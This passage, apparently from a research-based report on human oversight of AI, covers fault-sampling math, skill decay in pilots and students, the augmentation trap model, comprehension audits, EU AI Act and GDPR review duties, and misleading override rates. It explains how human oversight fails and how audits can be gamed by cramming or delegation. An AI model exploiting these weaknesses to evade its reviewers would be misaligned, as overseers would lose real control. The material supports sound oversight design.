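An organisation that cannot read everything can examine a random sample closely. If 1 percent of an agent's outputs are faulty, a sample of 300 will include at least one faulty output 95 percent of the time. But the reviewer also has to recognise the fault. If a share *q* of outputs is faulty and she recognises a share *r* of faults, her chance of finding at least one in *n* outputs is

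1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ

With 1 percent of outputs faulty, this gives:

| Share of faults she recognises | Chance of finding one in 300 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | About 300 |
| 50% | 78% | About 600 |
| 21% | 47% | About 1,425 |
| 5% | 14% | About 6,000 |

The 21 percent is close to the catch rate of committees that chose from an AI's ranked answers in Shi and colleagues' study. The 5 percent matches the catch rate of testers who had already seen 50 or more permission requests. Neither group was reviewing an agent's finished work, so the rates are only illustrations. An office can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the work they review.

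If each output takes 20 minutes to review, 300 outputs take 100 hours and 1,425 take 475 hours. Helping reviewers recognise more faults may be more efficient than having them review more outputs. Raising the recognition rate from 21 to 50 percent would save about 275 of the 475 hours, provided each review took no longer.

A sample in which the reviewer finds no faults is also weaker evidence if the reviewer tends to miss them. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 outputs, the office can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent are faulty. If the reviewer recognises only 21 percent of faults, that limit rises to about 4.7 percent.

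The formula is too optimistic if an agent keeps making the same mistake, because it treats each fault as a fresh chance for the reviewer to recognise it. A reviewer who doesn't know that the flies should be averaged individually will miss that shortcut in every output. A larger sample helps with that kind of fault only if somebody with the missing knowledge examines it.

Sampling also misses most faulty outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, a sample of 300 contains three of them on average, and the other 97 go unexamined. Finding one gives the office a reason to look for more, which helps if it can still correct them. If one bad action could erase the payroll records, the office has to block it in advance, because sampling would probably reveal it too late.

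## Keeping skill and understanding alive

Checking a sample of an agent's work reveals little if the reviewer can no longer recognise faults in it. Employers can try to preserve that ability by training reviewers on the AI's mistakes, having them do some cases without AI, rotating them between doing and reviewing, and making sure beginners still learn the job. These measures are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Most of the evidence for them comes from studies of pilots and students rather than people who review AI.

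### Training on the AI's mistakes

A referee who has seen the tool leave out a payslip knows that the error can happen and where to look for it. She rarely gets that experience with a reliable tool, so her employer has to provide it. Referees could spend an hour a month searching drafts for errors the tool has actually made, then discuss the ones they missed. For eight referees, that takes 96 hours a year, plus the time to prepare the drafts.

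General lessons about AI are probably not enough, as the trial in which trained Pakistani physicians received flawed advice suggests. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) concludes from research on aviation and medical monitoring that neither experience nor training reliably removes automation bias. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds that knowing a tool well doesn't improve people's reasoning about the subject they use it on.

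Practice at finding specific errors is more promising, but people may learn to find only those errors, as the students did in Becker and colleagues' letter searches. Training should therefore cover every common kind of mistake, and the office should update it when the supplier changes the model. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to learn the signs of their own fatigue, which takes little effort but helps only if overseers are allowed to stop work when they notice those signs.

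### What pilots forget

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, report that these pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well. But cognitive skills such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

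Airline pilots fly often, but computers do much of the work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their manual skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. All 16 had learned to navigate with older radio equipment, but none still practised doing so.

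About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time. This fell to 12 percent when they steered by hand with computer guidance, and to 7 percent when they steered without that guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using automation did worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the sample was small, and nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so some may always have been weaker at these tasks.

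Flying with some automation on was sometimes harder than flying with none. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases if they steered by hand but left the throttle on automatic, compared with 2 of 32 if they controlled both by hand. Practising without any automation may therefore not prepare a pilot for the failure of one system.

According to Casner and colleagues, American rules allow a pilot to go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, without passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which is more cognitively demanding.

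In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines on manual flying and monitoring. A post by bLizZuE in *AC 120-123*, on a pilots' forum, quotes its advice that pilots should at least periodically fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and practise with different combinations of systems off. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* noted that the draft was not prescriptive. Many airlines already let pilots switch systems off for practice, and crews routinely check the flight computer's descent calculation against a rough one of their own. But in the 2014 study, only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off.

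If office work follows the same pattern, a referee will still write clear paragraphs long after she has stopped noticing missing exhibits. Her practice should focus on weighing evidence and tracking what is in the file, and she will need it more often than she would need writing practice.

### Cases without AI and rotation

For a referee, deciding a case without the tool's draft is the equivalent of a pilot flying by hand. Suppose she reviews 50 drafts a week at 20 minutes each, and writing a ruling without the tool takes two hours. If she writes one of the 50 herself, her workload rises by 100 minutes, or 10 percent. The office can partly make up for the extra time by comparing her ruling with the tool's draft afterwards, since any disagreement may reveal an error in one or the other.

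The office should choose these cases at random. If referees choose, they will be tempted to pick short, simple ones, which exercise the wrong skills. Nobody has established how many cases are enough. Mengelkoch and colleagues showed that four months without any practice is too long for pilots, but a referee who reviews drafts every day still gets some practice.

Rotation gives people longer periods of full practice. A referee could review drafts for three weeks and write rulings without the tool in the fourth. In that fourth week she could write about eight rulings instead of reviewing 50 drafts, so the office would complete roughly a fifth fewer cases over the four weeks. But she would rebuild the habits of reading a whole file and working out the legal argument, and a lapse of attention would have time to wear off. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation mainly to protect attention.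 Moving people between tasks during the day could do that with less lost output, but it would give them less practice at deciding cases.

The evidence for both measures is indirect. Casner and colleagues showed which skills fade in pilots, but did not test whether a practice schedule prevents the loss. An office could test this by randomly assigning some referees to unaided cases and comparing the two groups' catch rates after a year, though it would need to pool its results with other offices.

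### Beginners who practise with a chatbot

Practice can maintain a skill only in people who have learned it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment on whether AI interferes with learning. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a high school in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without help.

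The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use an ordinary chatbot based on the language model GPT-4. A third group had a tutor based on the same model, which had teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes and had instructions to give hints but not answers. The approximate average scores were:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
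|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with students who had only books, students with the chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice and 17 percent lower on the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher in practice, with no detectable difference on the exam. The tutor prevented the harm, but the gains in practice did not carry over to solving problems alone.

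The chatbot's answers were correct only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues think its errors were not the main reason for the lower exam scores. Students often just asked it for the answer, so they missed the practice of working it out. The chatbot raised practice scores by an estimated 36 percentage points on problems it always got right, but lowered them by 9 points on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Students evidently accepted many wrong solutions. They also did not think they had learned less.

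This result applies best to trainee referees, who are also learning a task for the first time, and less to experienced reviewers. The students took the exam minutes after practising, so the experiment measured what they failed to learn rather than what they forgot. Experienced reviewers have already learned their job, although they become beginners again when a new law takes effect or they move to unfamiliar cases. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies, several of which found that the benefits of AI disappeared or reversed when people lost access to it.

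Other tools have not had this effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas the chatbot could do both. AI can also help students learn if it doesn't do the exercise for them. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a later experiment in which AI chose the sequence of problems for each student, and exam scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

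A benefits office could teach trainees on the same principle. They would write their first 100 rulings themselves, and the tool would offer hints such as "You have not discussed exhibit 7", using a list an experienced referee had checked. At two hours per ruling instead of 20 minutes, this would take each trainee an extra 167 hours, or about four working weeks, plus the supervisor's time. It takes more time per person than the other three measures, but without it the office will eventually have no one who can teach. Bainbridge described this danger for automated plants, and Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes it for the wider economy.

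### The augmentation trap

An employer may understand all this and still cut back on practice, as in Gan and Gan's model. Caosun and Aral use a mathematical model to study what happens when the manager who decides will leave before the loss appears. They assume that a worker's skill, *S*, moves towards her full potential when she works alone and decays when she uses AI. If *u* is the share of her work in which she relies on AI, and her full potential is 1, her skill changes at the rate

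κ × (1 − *u* − *S*)

where κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Someone who uses AI for half her work therefore ends up with half her potential skill. Her output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (α + β*S* − γ*u*)*u*

The first term is what she produces herself. In the second, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β is how much its contribution depends on her skill. The γ term reduces the benefit as she uses AI for more of her work, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

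In one of their examples, α is 0.8, β is 1.3 and κ is 0.3 per year. A manager who expects to stay for three years chooses to use AI for 26 percent of the work, whereas a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. If γ is 1 and usage stays constant at the manager's level, the worker's output first rises by 22 percent, and the manager's decision is profitable for as long as he stays. The worker's skill then declines, and after about five years, when the manager has already left, her output falls below what it was without AI. In the long run, it is 6 percent lower.

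The gain from AI can also be large enough to make up for the lost skill. Suppose β is 1, so that AI adds equally to everyone's output. If the employer discounts future output by 10 percent a year, it will adopt AI whenever α is above 0.75, but output will be higher in the long run only if α is above 1.25. Between those values, the employer knowingly accepts a long-run loss for early gains. At the manager's discount rate of 33 percent, that range widens to about 0.48 to 1.52.

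Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for cases in which the worker is worse off over her whole career than if AI had never arrived. In the example with the three-year manager, the worker narrowly escapes the trap if only her output counts, because the early gains slightly outweigh the later losses. She falls into it if she also values her skill for other reasons, such as being able to find another job.

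The trap can be worse for beginners. When β is well below 1, the AI helps unskilled workers most, so they use it most and learn least. Under some conditions, workers who start above a certain skill level reach their full potential, while those who start below it lose their skill entirely. The order of training therefore matters a great deal, because the tool may be harmless to someone who learned the job before using it.

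These results depend on numbers that Caosun and Aral chose for illustration rather than estimated from a workplace. They also depend on the assumption that AI use never builds skill, which the less experienced Norwegian doctors' improvement gives some reason to doubt. Other models give similar results, though. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that AI can reduce a workforce's productivity by lowering its skill, and that deliberately making the AI less convenient can help. In *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends the model to whole generations of staff, the manager's accounts record the savings but not the lost skill.

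Caosun and Aral therefore propose regular tests without AI and suggest linking managers' bonuses to how their former staff's skills develop. They doubt awareness alone will help, because the employer in their model already knows what will happen.

### The least a reviewer has to understand

An office that pays for practice has to decide how much skill is enough. Reviewers do not need to be able to do everything the AI does. Lin and colleagues define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the minimum understanding a person needs in a particular role for her oversight to be meaningful. It consists of three abilities, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another:

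- She can test whether an output is right, beyond noticing that it sounds plausible.
- She can rebuild the reasoning behind it when the AI is wrong or unavailable.
- She can recognise when evidence is missing or the case is too uncertain, and stop or refer it.

For a referee, this might mean finding a planted error in a draft, explaining from the file why the statute applies, and noticing that a case can't be decided until the employer produces its call log. She would not need to remember section numbers or write quickly. Lin and colleagues insist that people show these abilities without AI, since a reviewer could read out the AI's explanation without understanding it.

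They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, because routine cases hide the loss until an unusual one requires what the reviewer has forgotten. This is plausible for a single emergency, but they offer no measurements of a threshold. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers' results rose steadily with skill, with no obvious jump. An office can still set a minimum standard, as driving examiners do, without assuming that performance drops sharply just below it.

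If reviewers fall short, Lin and colleagues recommend that the employer redesign the work, narrow the reviewer's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. They warn that checks on understanding become a formality if the employer rewards only speed.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn Lin and colleagues' principle into a procedure, the comprehension audit, for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, and they are responsible for it even if AI agents did nearly all of it.

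The auditors choose some pieces of work at random and others because they are important or show signs of careless review. They study the code, the results and the record of decisions before they tell the team. The meeting then takes place at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. It lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the defence of a thesis. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. How much they have to know depends on the subject:

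| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour, which the field itself cannot yet explain |

At least one member of the team has to give an adequate answer to each important question, but no one has to know everything. The auditors are supposed to judge what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since.

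The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important areas, or gaps left by a colleague who recently departed, and it sets a deadline for closing them. If there is even one critical gap, the grade is a failure, and the company must halt the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

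The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a new meeting. The halt stays in force during the appeal. A failure must not affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

### Cost and gaming

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's. These figures exclude the time to give the auditors access and introduce them to the work. The company's share is small, but auditors with the necessary expertise are scarce.

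The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are, as it does when sampling an agent's outputs. If a team would fail on a quarter of its work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. If it would fail on 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits. If the auditors recognised only half of the failures, 17 audits of the first team would have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one.

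Teams might try to cram or rehearse for an audit. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but an AI that can explain a codebase overnight makes cramming more effective than it used to be. A team could also appoint one member to understand everything while the others approve changes without reading them. The team would pass because the standard applies to its members collectively. That might be acceptable if the appointed member understood each change before its release, but if she caught up afterwards, the audit would have missed the failure it was meant to find. Auditors may also be lenient if the company pays them or can end their access.

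Nobody has yet shown that comprehension audits work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits have not been tried in practice and that the grading criteria are immature. They also concede that if the pilot found few gaps, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was too weak to detect that they didn't. One remedy would be to borrow the method of seeded errors and audit some volunteers who had read only an AI's summary of the work. If these volunteers passed, the audit would be too easy.

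A benefits office could try a much cheaper version. A senior referee would pick a ruling a colleague signed the day before and ask her which facts decided it and what would have changed the result. She could consult the file but not the AI. The office could then check whether the referees who answer well also catch more seeded errors. If they don't, the conversation is measuring how well people talk about their work, and the office should spend the time on practice instead.

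## Giving reviewers authority, time and responsibility

A referee may understand a case well enough to pass any audit and still sign a wrong draft, because her manager disapproves of rejecting drafts or her next hearing starts in five minutes. Her employer controls both the pressure and the schedule. The EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit how employers may use that control. They are the most detailed legal attempt so far to define what a human reviewer must be able to do, though neither governs a state office in Nevada.

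### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. An office cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.

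The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider, which is the company that supplies the system, must enable reviewers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
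- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

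None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A European benefits office that installs a drafting tool today could run it for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it.

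The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which are supposed to set out how companies can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. The same amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

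### Duties that a dependent reviewer can meet only on paper

A reviewer who relies on the AI to check the AI can appear to fulfil all five duties:

| Duty | What could pass for compliance | What it would take in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and spot malfunctions | A certificate from a training course | She knows which errors the tool makes, and someone tracks its performance across cases |
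| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on every screen | She catches seeded errors |
| Interpret the output | She can repeat the AI's explanation | She can check the decisive claims without the AI |
| Override | A reject button | She has the time to write her own ruling and no reason to fear doing so |
| Stop | A stop button | She knows when to press it, and the office can work without the tool |

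An office can fix the problems in the last two rows by changing its rules and staffing. Those in the first and third are harder to fix because they depend on what the reviewer can know. More authority won't help a referee interpret a medical report that only the tool can explain to her. One person also can't easily see that a system is deteriorating, as Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment showed.

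The duty on automation bias is unusual among the five. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will think posting a notice is enough to comply. They argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, since Article 14 demands effective oversight. Warnings alone did not stop over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

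The duty also falls only on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer should bear at least part of it, because the deployer controls the workload, the training and the office atmosphere, all of which can contribute to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read a matching duty into Article 26, though its text does not mention the bias.

Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval doesn't prove that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, including time stamps. A referee who approves a ruling 40 seconds after opening a 300-page file would have to explain how she reviewed it. But a long interval proves little, since she may have left the draft open while doing something else.

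Sometimes there is no agreement on what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers the results unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's and the tool fails its provider's test. But the reviewer must apply discrimination law, which depends more on context than on a fixed threshold. If she lets the result stand, a court would struggle to tell whether she deferred to the tool or exercised judgment.

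A provider could also overcorrect for automation bias. If it fears a fine, it might design the screen to make reviewers doubt everything. They would then send back more drafts that were sound, and claimants would wait longer for correct rulings.

### When a reviewer's involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A decision with real human involvement falls outside it, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer for show. To prevent this, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

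A process may count as automated decision-making even if a human signs off at the end. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers practical advice rather than a legal interpretation, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but frequently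 followed the rating.

A reviewer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A Nevada referee has authority over the ruling and heard the witnesses herself, so she might well satisfy the guidelines if she reads the file. But if she overturns more correct drafts than wrong ones, her involvement makes decisions worse and is not meaningful by the EDPS's definition. An office can use its rules and records to establish whether a referee satisfies the guidelines, but it needs to test referees on drafts with known errors to establish whether they improve decisions.

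### Advisers who could overrule an algorithm

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they received. An adviser could change the category, so in principle each person had a human safeguard.

The EDPS gives several reasons why the safeguard failed. Advisers had too many clients and too little training. The system presented its results in a way that was hard to assess, and advisers had no clear guidelines on when or how to depart from them. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An adviser could accept the category without doing anything further, but if she disagreed, she had to build her own case for a different one without enough time, and perhaps defy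 her manager.

The EDPS explains why advisers might have deferred, but it does not measure how much they deferred. It does not report how often they changed a category or how many minutes they had for each client.

The Polish advisers needed permission to disagree, but permission is of little use if reviewers have no reason to check the output. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power to override the notices and knew enough to do so, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

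In *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow (2021) interviewed front-line public officials who used algorithmic tools and found that deference to the tools was rare. Most combined the tool's output with their own judgment, and others ignored it. How they used a tool seemed to depend partly on whether they understood it, saw value in it and had a chance to modify it.

The contrast with Poland may reflect these conditions, but it may also reflect the method, since people who defer out of habit may sincerely describe themselves as exercising judgment. Snow's interviews are good evidence that using a tool doesn't inevitably lead officials to approve its output without scrutiny, but weaker evidence of how many errors those officials caught. The officials who ignored their tools weren't supervising them, even though they weren't deferring to them.

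### Institutions that expect their overseers to fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that institutions should plan for overseers who lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who correct it afterwards.

Referees and auditors need protection against different failures. A referee may lack the time to check a draft or the courage to reject it. An auditor can spend a day on one case and see patterns across hundreds, but she may go easy on an agency that pays her. The claimant may also have gone months without benefits by the time she finds an error, so a better auditor cannot fully make up for a referee who has no time.

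Laux borrows his solution from democratic theory. Citizens have better grounds for trusting a government when elections, courts and limited terms guard against officials abusing their power. He calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust" and proposes six principles. An agency would have to justify its use of the system in detail and be open about how oversight works, including test results. Several people would share in decisions, and overseers would serve limited terms. No single body would have too broad a mandate, and people affected could go to court.

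Limited terms make more sense for auditors than for referees, who need years to learn the job. Shared decisions have a clearer benefit. The EDPS recommends that a second person check critical decisions, either after seeing the first verdict or independently. If two reviewers work independently, each catches 60 percent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 84 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But if both miss the same errors because they could find them only with the AI's help, the second reviewer catches no additional errors.

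Distrust also fails when everyone involved shares the same priorities. The EDPS cites a European Commission study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI than a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A second reviewer from the same company might agree with the first. Laux offers his principles as a framework for local arrangements, not a guarantee.

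### Whether responsibility makes people careful

There is some evidence that reviewers pay more attention when they have to answer for their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested people working with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were more likely to notice problems the aid had missed, and less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

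Professional pilots reacted differently in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Telling them that they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This second finding is only a correlation, and more careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. Still, the study suggests that employers cannot make experienced staff feel responsible just by telling them they are, presumably because such staff already know that their decisions matter.

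What people are accountable for also matters. Management held Robodebt's staff accountable for the volume of notices, which gave them a reason to look less closely. The law allows a similar mistake if an office can satisfy an inspector with a complete set of signatures.

The main objection to relying on responsibility is that people can be held responsible for outcomes they had no real control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

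A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why such cases are hard to judge. An Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She could have been watching the road, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had relied on one person to prevent a death in a job where attention predictably fails, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's system did too little to ensure that she watched the road. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

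The objection shows only that each person should answer for what she controls, which still leaves reviewers responsible for some failures. A referee who never opened the file is at fault because she could have opened it. If she read the file but missed an error in a document that only the AI could interpret, whoever made her signature the safeguard is at fault. If she had six minutes for a check that takes 45, her manager should answer for it.

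### Minutes, rejections and a say in the system

An office can work out how long a reviewer needs per draft by timing careful reviews of a few dozen typical drafts. Suppose a full check takes 45 minutes on average and 80 drafts arrive each day. That is 60 hours of work, but eight reviewers with six hours a day for reviewing have only 48. They can fully check 64 drafts, or spend 36 minutes on each of the 80. The office needs ten reviewers to check every draft fully. If it cannot hire two more, it should decide openly which drafts will get a lighter check, rather than leave each reviewer to choose what to skip.

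The calculation should include the time it takes to disagree. If writing a new ruling takes two hours and managers count only finished cases, a referee who rejects a draft falls behind by more than two cases. The office can avoid this by crediting her for those hours.

Reviewers who reject the AI's output need protection from extra scrutiny as well as from quotas. Nevada's agency, which investigates when a referee disagrees with the AI, could also investigate an equal number of randomly chosen cases in which the referee agreed. Disagreement would then attract no more attention than agreement, and the agency would find errors that referees missed. The rules should also forbid managers from banning overrides, as some managers in Poland did, and give referees someone outside their own office to whom they can report a ban.

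Reviewers should have a say in how the system works, which also addresses the first two kinds of powerlessness on Tummers's scale. They know which errors recur and which screens make evidence hard to find. But serving on a committee gives them little influence if the committee can't change anything. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A benefits office could let its referees decide what the review screen shows, require a written answer to every fault they report, and let them suspend the tool for a type of case during an investigation.

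### Two readings of a low override rate

An override rate is the share of an AI's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to collect, and publishing it would let outsiders ask questions that they could not ask about Poland's advisers using only the EDPS's account. But a low rate can mean either that the AI is good or that reviewers are not checking its outputs. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged.

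Two invented offices show how much the figure can conceal. Both review 1,000 drafts and override 50:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts from the AI | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 50 | 40 |
| Correct drafts overridden | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 0 | 160 |

Office A's reviewers are perfect, while Office B's miss four errors in five. More generally, if *a* is the share of drafts that are correct, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct drafts that reviewers override, the override rate is

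(1 − *a*)*c* + *af*

No one can work out three unknowns from one number, so the office also has to publish the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch and the share of approved cases that experienced referees decide differently when they judge a random sample afresh. In Office B, the referees would find an error in about one in six approved drafts.

Changes in the override rate are also informative if the office knows what else changed. Suppose the rate rises from 5 to 9 percent after the office gives referees more time and stops singling out those who disagree with the AI for investigation. If most of the additional overrides turn out to be right, the old rate was low partly because referees had been holding back. If most are wrong, the office has made referees too ready to object.

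The office should not set a target for how often referees override drafts. Referees who must override at least 5 percent can meet the target by rejecting sound drafts, and those who must stay below 5 percent can sign whatever arrives once they reach the limit.

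## Deciding whether human review is worth keeping

Even when reviewers have time, authority and protection from their managers, most of the drafts they reject may be sound. An office that finds this out can try to improve the review or consider whether to keep it. Some scholars think offices should drop human review in many cases.

### The argument for committing to the AI

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2026) argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones. They then see no need for advice, so they ignore the AI when following it would help most.

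Suppose a worker stopped turning up without telling anyone, and the employer has letters that prove it. The referee thinks this is clearly misconduct. The AI's draft cites an exception for people fleeing domestic violence, but she deletes it as a needless complication. She would have taken the draft more seriously if the case had seemed difficult to her.

Himmelreich compares a decision maker who misjudges difficulty to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. If she knows she misjudges it, she should commit in advance to following the AI. If she doesn't commit, Himmelreich holds that third parties may do it for her. An agency could therefore take away her power to override the AI.

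Unlike Odysseus, who knew which danger he faced and when it would end, a referee would have to commit to following the tool without knowing where it will fail. She would also lose the power to correct it when she knows something it missed, such as the sister's phone number. An office that had committed to following the failing AI in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment would have ended up with zero accuracy, as the AI did. Himmelreich limits his conclusion to "some situations", and the commitment makes sense only if somebody else is watching for a malfunction.

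### The argument that review excuses bad systems

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

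Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly override algorithms' advice, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. However, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

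Green also objects that a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable. Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged that a risk score was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they could decide how much weight to give it. If judges cannot tell when the score is wrong, this discretion protects nobody and lets the vendor and the agency shift the blame to the judges. *Humanwashing* (2026) uses its title to describe a similar marketing practice, in which a "human in the loop" label makes a product seem safer than it is.

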